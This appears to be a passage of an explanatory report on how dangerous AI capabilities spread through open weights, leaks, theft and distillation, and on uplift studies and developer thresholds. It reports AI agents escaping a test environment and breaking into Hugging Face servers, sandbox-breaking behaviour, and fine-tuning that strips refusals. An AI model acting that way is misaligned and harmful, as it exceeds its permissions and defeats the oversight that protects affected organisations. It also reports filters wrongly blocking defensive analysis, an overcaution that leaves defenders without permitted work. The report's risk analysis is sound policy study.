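# The rapid spread of dangerous AI capabilities and the lack of early warning

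## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

The most capable AI models have some abilities that would be dangerous if misused, and for now a handful of companies decide who may use them. Some researchers think this control is temporary. They argue that an ability to cause mass harm could spread from a few developers to almost anyone within months, through deliberate publication, theft or imitation, and that the people defending against it could learn of it too late. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The company expected the same ability to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using it safely.

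Whether the worry is right depends on several separate claims, most of them about how long things take.

### Weights, and who holds them

A current AI model is a network of simple computing units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that fix how strongly each unit influences the next. Training sets the weights. The model produces an output for an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats across billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

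After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or change it. One way to change it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to improve a general model at reading medical scans or writing in a minority language. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and someone who later obtains the weights can use it to train the model to comply with them.

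A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat application. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private.

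Safeguards are measures against misuse. Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they are copied along with them. Filters, monitoring and account bans are part of the service that runs the model, so they don't cover a copy of the weights run elsewhere. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because it runs the system those accounts were using, whereas nobody can monitor a model on a stranger's computer in the same way.

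Not every open-weight model is a hazard. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), write that risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and rejects the idea that open models are inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones. The argument about rapid spread is compatible with most of this because it concerns only dangerous capabilities, which most published models lack. These are things a model can do that would let its users, or the model itself, cause harm on a very large scale.

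### Where the argument comes from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early statement of the argument. The white paper has 24 contributors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It reserves the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities. In this report, a frontier model is simply one of the most capable in existence at a given date.

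The paper names three problems for regulators. The unexpected capabilities problem is that abilities can appear suddenly during training, or after release, when users find better ways of prompting a model or connect it to new tools. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing deployed models. The proliferation problem arises because making a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one was vastly cheaper, so many more people could afford to misuse such a model than to create it. They could get the model through open release, reproduction or theft, and theft can happen before the developer deploys it.

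The argument about the lack of warning combines these problems. Anderljung and colleagues note in passing that nobody may know how important it was to contain a model until someone has published, copied or stolen it.

They back the proliferation problem with a short table of precedents:

| Earlier model | What followed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN (NVIDIA, realistic faces) | NVIDIA published the model itself | Immediate |
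| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, protein structures) | OpenFold, a published reproduction by outside researchers | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, text) | Gopher, a stronger model from DeepMind | About 7 months |
| LLaMA (Meta, text) | Users posted the weights online, against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, text) | Alpaca, a Stanford imitation that cost under $600 | About 3 months |

The five intervals are useful as history, but they measure different things. NVIDIA chose to publish, while the LLaMA weights leaked from people who had permission to use them. Gopher shows how fast a rich competitor caught up, which is weak evidence of what the public could download, and DeepMind did not announce it until a year after the date used in the table. Alpaca copied ChatGPT's style better than its substance, and the paper notes in a footnote that later research found the method falls short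 of the larger model. OpenFold took two years and is closest to the case that matters, in which outsiders rebuild an ability and give it away. Anderljung and colleagues add that the examples are not necessarily typical or the earliest of their kind. They estimated that, in general, others commonly reproduced or improved on new results from models offered through a service within one to two years. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap between the best closed and open models at under a year.

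### The five premises

Put in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Some capabilities could cause a catastrophe in the hands of a few people.
2. Such capabilities spread within months of their first appearance.
3. The spread cannot be undone.
4. No reliable sign warns of them in advance.
5. Defences take longer to prepare than the time available.

The conclusion is that a catastrophic capability could be in general circulation before anyone is ready for it.

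Official opinion has moved towards the first premise. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers (in their reports) and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. An attack can be a credible concern without being likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a description of the development and spread of such models as a low-probability, high-impact risk.

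Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives a general economic reason to expect AI capabilities to spread quickly. The cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. This supports the claim that capabilities spread rapidly, but it does not by itself show that they spread within months rather than years.

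Irreversibility is the least disputed of the five, at least for published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says there is "no undo button". A website can take down a download page, but it cannot delete the copies already on other people's machines.

The case for premise 4 is more conditional. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, points out that many oversight proposals assume powerful models need huge, visible computing clusters. Smaller models, and training spread over many sites, would weaken that assumption and be harder for regulators to see. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that if AI systems took over much of AI research, AI could advance faster than governments can recognise new threats. These are reasons to expect poor warning, but they don't show that good warning is impossible.

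The 2023 paper mostly omits premise 5. It mentions measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA but leaves the hardening of society to others. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) took up that work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, where they define adaptation as reducing the expected harm when a given capability has spread to a given extent. How fast society can adapt is an open question, and people are now watching adaptation happen in computer security. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and he interprets reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

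The premises support the conclusion in different ways. Without premise 1, what spreads would be only a nuisance. Without premise 3, a government could still act after release by recalling the model, which would limit the damage to the months in between. The other three premises are about durations, and the conclusion requires only that defences take longer than the warning and the spread combined. If spread took two years, there was no warning, and defences took three years, premise 2 would be false but defenders would still be a year late. If spread took five months and defences took four, premise 2 would be true but the defences would be ready in time. So even a good objection to one of these three premises does not settle the matter without estimates for the other two.

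The premises don't imply any particular response either. Toner lists five steps of her own and accepts the first four. She rejects the last, that only a strict regime against the spread of dangerous models can manage the risk, because she expects such a regime to become more invasive and less effective as the capability gets cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also grants that people can misuse AI. It notes that controls on nuclear weapons came at an enormous price and were enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

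### The timing condition

Three durations make the sum explicit. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in a model without access controls. Warning time is how long before that first appearance defenders know the capability is coming. Response time is how long they need, once they know, to make it survivable. Defenders are ready if

$$\text{warning time} + \text{lag} \geq \text{response time}.$$

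This inequality organizes the report's argument but is not an established result. Suppose the lag is 5 months and the response time is 12. Defenders then need 7 months' warning before any model has the capability. If they find out on the day it first appears, they have 5 months and finish 7 months late.

Warning time can also be negative, meaning that defenders learn of a capability after it first appears. A developer may not have tested for an ability that its customers later discover, or may know of it and tell nobody outside. If defenders learn of the capability 2 months after it first appears, 3 months of the lag remain and they finish 9 months late. If they learn of it after 5 months, it is already public and they still have all 12 months of work to do. If they learn of it any later, attackers may have it before defenders know it exists.

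By this accounting, a month is worth the same whether it comes from a delayed release, an earlier forecast or faster repairs. Toner calls the usable time an "adaptation buffer", and she would lengthen it at both ends, with modest delays in release and better forecasting.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of release decisions, includes a closely related condition. A developer may give chosen defenders private access to an AI model before publishing it. Commey writes that this head start is valuable only if the defenders finish deploying protection before the public release and before adversaries obtain an adequate substitute.

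The timing condition uses one lag for everybody, which Commey's model shows is a simplification. A state agency may steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains free software can do neither. With the rates Commey assumes for illustration, well-equipped adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43. After one year, such an adversary would have a substitute with a probability of about 61%, and a defender with about 50%, so withholding the model would slow the defenders more. Casual criminals have hardly any substitutes and gain nearly the full ability on the day of release. The lag to public release is therefore the right one to watch if the fear is that "almost anyone" could gain a dangerous ability, but it can overstate the time left before a capable state or gang has it.

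A disaster does not necessarily follow if the condition fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important AI advances with the time an adequate response takes, and cautions that a mismatch does not show that existing safeguards are inadequate, since restrictions already in place may cover the new behaviour. Even if the condition is met, someone may get past the safeguards on a closed model and do harm before the lag is over.

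### Adoption, accidents and proliferation

In this report, proliferation means the spread of a capability to actors whom neither its first developer nor a government can restrain. It differs from adoption, which Bengio and colleagues define as people or organisations starting to use a new technology. They count at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week. Most of this use could happen through closed services without proliferation, as long as the developers can still watch for abuse and cut people off. Proliferation can also happen with almost no users, for example if a single criminal group obtains a stolen copy of a system.

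A single accident at a developer, however serious, also differs from proliferation. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in showed what the agents could do, but outsiders did not obtain the agents' weights. If they had, it would also have been a case of proliferation.

CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack, because the safety restrictions on advanced closed models misclassified its analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had argued in a letter that July that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers use. If they are right, response time depends partly on the lag, because keeping a capability closed for longer gives defenders more time but can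 also deprive some of them of tools they would use during that time.

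## What makes an AI capability dangerous enough

The first premise of the argument is that some AI capabilities could let a few people cause a catastrophe. People debating this premise often fail to distinguish between what a model can do, how much it helps a particular person, and how much its release adds to what people could do without it.

### Capability, uplift and marginal risk

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software and turning them into working attacks without human guidance. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno writes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. Proving difficult theorems is an impressive skill, but it may not weaken any such constraint.

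Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm, so it depends on the person as well as the model. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three of the model group did. An experienced virologist could probably write the plan unaided and would gain much less from the same model.

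Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a new open-weight model can accurately describe a dangerous pathogen, but an online encyclopedia already contains the same description, publishing the model adds very little risk. It would also add little if an equally capable model were already free to download, however dangerous the capability was.

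### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general case for worrying about premise 1, starting from a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

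Bostrom thinks secrecy would have failed. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the physicists it forced out would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. No government could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries in the world either. Eventually people would have destroyed many cities, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

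The number of people with access matters because a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. When only a handful of governments have a weapon, there is a good chance that nobody in control of it belongs to this group, but if almost everyone has it, somebody in the group almost certainly does too.

Bostrom counts the world as vulnerable if almost anyone could do moderate damage with very little effort, or if a small group could do extreme damage with a fair amount of work, so no single attacker has to be able to destroy everything. He imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such teams could each make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, one successful team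 would be enough, and he expects that some team would succeed within a few years.

Bostrom's standard for devastation is high: the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Premise 1 requires much less. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology is coming, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none is.

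The economist Robin Hanson replied in a sceptical post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology say that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. This is a fair criticism, because the thought experiment explains what would follow if mass destruction became easy but provides no evidence that it is becoming easy. However, a record of past attacks would be a poor guide to a capability that no attacker has had, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence of safety.

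### The arithmetic of many holders

A simple formula makes Bostrom's point about access more exact. Suppose *n* people or organisations hold a capability, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

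| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The risk rises from negligible in the top row to above 50% in the bottom row only because there are more holders, none of them any more malicious or careless than those in the top row. This is the main argument against proliferation, and it depends on several assumptions.

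The formula assumes that each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe is independent of the others', but a single unknown fact may affect them all. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the capability works as feared, and that if it does, each holder has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Each holder's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000, and ten holders still produce a risk of about 0.1%. But with 10,000 holders the risk is about 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that nobody can succeed. Uncertainty about whether the capability works therefore lowers the estimate a great deal when many people have access, but hardly at all when few do. Bostrom expects one attack to give other people the idea, which would raise the number of catastrophes but not the chance of a first one.

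Intent matters even more, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. If the true figure were 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk would be 0.1% with 10,000 holders and 63% with 10 million. Steven Adler's *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) accepts that few people want to harm others with biological weapons. Bostrom's counterexamples are Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work were scientists, but that does not prove that any of them meant to attack anyone.

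The first ten holders of a capability are likely to be companies with security staff and a lot to lose, while the next ten thousand include people who went looking for it. Using a single average for *p* ignores this difference and probably overstates the danger of narrow access relative to wide access.

The last assumption is that a holder has everything an attack requires, but someone who downloads a model has only a file. If one in a hundred of 10,000 downloaders also has the laboratory, materials and skill for a biological attack, only 100 people count as holders, and the yearly risk is 1%. How far a model can replace those other requirements is an empirical question.

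### Dangerous compared with what

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for working out marginal risk. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other people adapt to their own uses. For each kind of misuse, the method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
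2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six of them incomplete. They stress that the six may still be right, but argue that these studies are not enough on their own to show that open models increase the risk to society.

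They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to find. So applying the method does not automatically lead to the conclusion that open release is safe.

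The verdict on software flaws explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024 but are much less certain after the advances of 2026. Kapoor and colleagues also note that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, can't cover threats that nobody has thought of, and doesn't make developers and online platforms coordinate.

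Applying the test to successive releases creates a further problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of open releases could reach a very dangerous level without any clear jump along the way. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, which is the total danger regardless of what is already available.

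The baseline can also go out of date after a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm will follow, since users can train an open model further and weaken its protections. It recommends agreeing on what would trigger a new evaluation, which could at least inform the next release decision.

### A laboratory trial with novices

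Most studies of biological uplift have tested people's written work, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

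The participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters that normally screen such requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

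Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, the main measure, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

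Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result on the main measure is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect, such as AI turning most beginners into competent virologists within two months.

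The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because the participants were beginners with only four hours of training in using AI. Someone with more experience of biology or AI might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

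Their results are also consistent with the much larger uplift in the study of written plans, because a model can help a beginner produce a plausible plan without giving them the manual skill or judgement to carry it out.

### A deliberately worsened model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They produced versions that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained them further in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not have built such a model from scratch.

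They then compared the worsened versions with three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In OpenAI's biology tests, the worsened gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

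The extra training in hacking made little difference. The versions of gpt-oss all scored below o3, and no model completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. They failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the version trained to be more dangerous fell short of the company's "High" danger level in both fields. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release the model.

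Two choices of baseline affect the estimate of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already download and overstated what gpt-oss added. In biology, though, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards. If those safeguards stop most attackers in practice, most attackers could not use o3's abilities, and the comparison with o3 understates what publishing gpt-oss added.

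Both studies cover models from mid-2025, so neither can set an upper limit on what 2026 models can do. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they tested was well below High in hacking ability, but thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Thirteen months later, OpenAI placed a model at the level above High. The biology trial cannot show whether better advice from a model would help beginners finish the work, or whether their lack of practical skill would hold them back just as much.

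### Where developers draw the line

Developers have to decide what to do before the evidence is complete, so some set thresholds, which are capability levels they define in advance and commit to meeting with stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that lets them create a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025.

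The level above is Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach this level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to do so. According to the company, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each stage, if it has suitable tools and access.

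Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with only basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. According to Adler, Anthropic first raised the alarm at a level much like CB-1 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It strengthened its safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could help ordinary people make and use biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model could. Adler, who used to lead such testing at OpenAI, concedes that Anthropic may have been mistaken and that materials may be a bigger obstacle than it thought, but he doesn't think anyone should count on that.

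In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 said that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it still fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among its policy changes, so judgements made on different dates may not use the same standard.

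By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the widely available form, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions. The two forms differ in their safeguards, which would not constrain someone who stole the weights, so a threshold has to be based on what the underlying model can do.

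OpenAI's standards are changing too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use, and it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

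These thresholds show what the developers consider dangerous enough, and two leading companies now say that at least some of their models are close to or past a threshold. The thresholds are weaker as independent evidence for premise 1, because each company writes its own definitions, runs most of the tests and can change the rules. A company may have commercial reasons to set a threshold too high, but also some reason to advertise how powerful its models are. The levels also don't form a common scale. The High level in biology is about how much a model helps a novice, while OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is about what a model can do without human guidance.

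### What a model can and cannot supply

Musheno compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. The rungs are money, expertise, equipment and access, and attackers start with different ones. An AI model can add some of the missing rungs, and how many depends heavily on the field.

| What an attack needs | Cyber | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
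| Knowledge and planning | A model can supply most of it | A model can supply much of it |
| Carrying out the work | A model can operate computers and networks directly | People need laboratory skills and time |
| Materials | Computing power and a network connection | Biological materials and specialised equipment |
| Checking whether it works | Often quick, by running the code | Slow, through physical experiments |

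Cyber attacks take place entirely on computers, and developers can train models on coding tasks whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI's agents carried out most of the steps of a serious intrusion when they broke into Hugging Face. They escaped their test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained wider permissions and moved from one system to another. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Help Net Security reports, although finding known flaws again may be easier than finding new ones.

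The damage from a successful intrusion depends on what the system controls, how quickly its owners notice and how well they can recover, so breaking in is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The need for stealth can also limit an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their worsened model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker can fail that often when studying a copy of a program in private, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

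In biology, models are good at explaining, designing and troubleshooting, but they cannot supply cells, chemicals or practical laboratory skill. Musheno describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. This was a striking advance in design, but it took expert scientists, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. This kind of help is most useful to a well-equipped laboratory or a trained insider, who already has the materials and skills that a model can't provide. The limitation is even clearer for nuclear weapons, because no model can supply enriched uranium.

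So premise 1 faces a different difficulty in each field. Cyber is closer to Bostrom's case of harm that is moderate but extremely easy to cause. A model can do most of the work, and the total damage depends on how many people use it and how well defenders cope. In biology, a single success might be enough to cause extreme harm, but it is unclear whether AI has made that even moderately easy. It had not done so for beginners in the summer of 2025, when about 95% of those with access to AI failed to complete the three central tasks in a laboratory with all the equipment and materials provided.

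## How a capability spreads

The second premise is that dangerous capabilities spread within months. They can spread in four ways: a developer can publish a model's weights, someone can leak or steal them, another developer can train a model on the original model's outputs, or another developer can reach the same capability through its own research. These routes differ in what the recipient gets, how much it costs and who could prevent the spread.

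### Open release

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the most capability for the least effort. Anyone who downloads them has the whole model, including any abilities its developer never noticed. The download is usually free, so the recipient pays only to run the model, which can be cheap. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 rivals leading American models at autonomous tasks and costs roughly half as much to run.

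Whether giving a model away makes commercial sense depends on the developer's position. Kembery thinks it would be "financial suicide" for the maker of a leading model to put its weights, design and training data online without restrictions. A company that is behind has less to lose. Antena 3 CNN's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială* reports that Chinese developers, who have less hardware and investment than their American rivals, turned to open models, which are easier to adopt and so reach a wider market. Many customers also want to run a model on their own servers to keep control of sensitive data.

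A developer can publish a model and still charge for it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the model has 2.8 trillion weights and few customers own enough hardware to run it. 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports an executive as saying that the largest share of Moonshot's revenue comes from selling access to models on its own servers.

Open release can also hurt competitors, because a free model limits what they can charge for a slightly better one. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, complained that open weights are a decelerating force and reduce the commercial return on frontier models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but if Ball is right, open release spreads today's capabilities faster while slowing the arrival of new ones.

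Until publication, the developer can decide not to publish, and its government could forbid it to. But the capability stays closed only if every developer that has it holds back. If five developers have it, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping it closed, the chance that all five do so is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%.

### Leaks and theft

A leak gives the recipient the same file as an open release, but without the developer's permission. Meta offered the LLaMA weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and in March 2023 somebody posted them on a public forum. Copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems, because the company had already given the weights to many people and was relying on all of them to keep to the terms.

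Stealing weights that a company keeps private is harder. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the think tank RAND, defines five security levels, each based on the strongest kind of attack that a developer could probably withstand.

| Security level | Attacks it should probably stop | Rough size of such an operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
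| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The cost of stealing a model depends mostly on how well its developer protects it. If a developer is at security level 3, an operation costing $10 million might obtain a model that cost hundreds of millions to develop. The RAND report recommends keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. However, a developer can't isolate the weights completely, because the servers that answer customers' requests need them to run.

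No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, since a victim might not notice a theft and a successful spy would have reason to keep quiet. In 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such secrets can make a comparable model cheaper to build, but the thief still has to build it. The unauthorised access that developers have described in most detail since then is the use of fake accounts to collect a model's answers, which does not expose the weights either.

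If a model's weights leak to a public forum, everyone gets access to them at once. A state that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so the theft would give one capable adversary early access without making the model widely available.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires similar abilities. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce answers like them.

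Language models write text one small piece, or token, at a time, and give each possible next token a probability. If the teacher answered a prompt *x* with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$, the simplest form of distillation adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here *q* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. *L* is zero if the student gives every token in the teacher's answer a probability of 1, and it grows as the answer becomes less probable under the student. After training on enough answers, the student also responds more like the teacher to prompts that are new to both.

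The student's developer gets the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompts it sent, but not the teacher's weights, and it needs a reasonably capable model of its own to train. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because it includes the steps as well as the answer. American developers now hide much of this reasoning from customers.

Distillation is a common and often legitimate method. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing systems.

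Collecting the data is cheap by industry standards. At an assumed 3 cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $480,000. The student's developer still has to pay for its own model and its training, so distillation saves only part of the cost of catching up.

### The allegations of 2026

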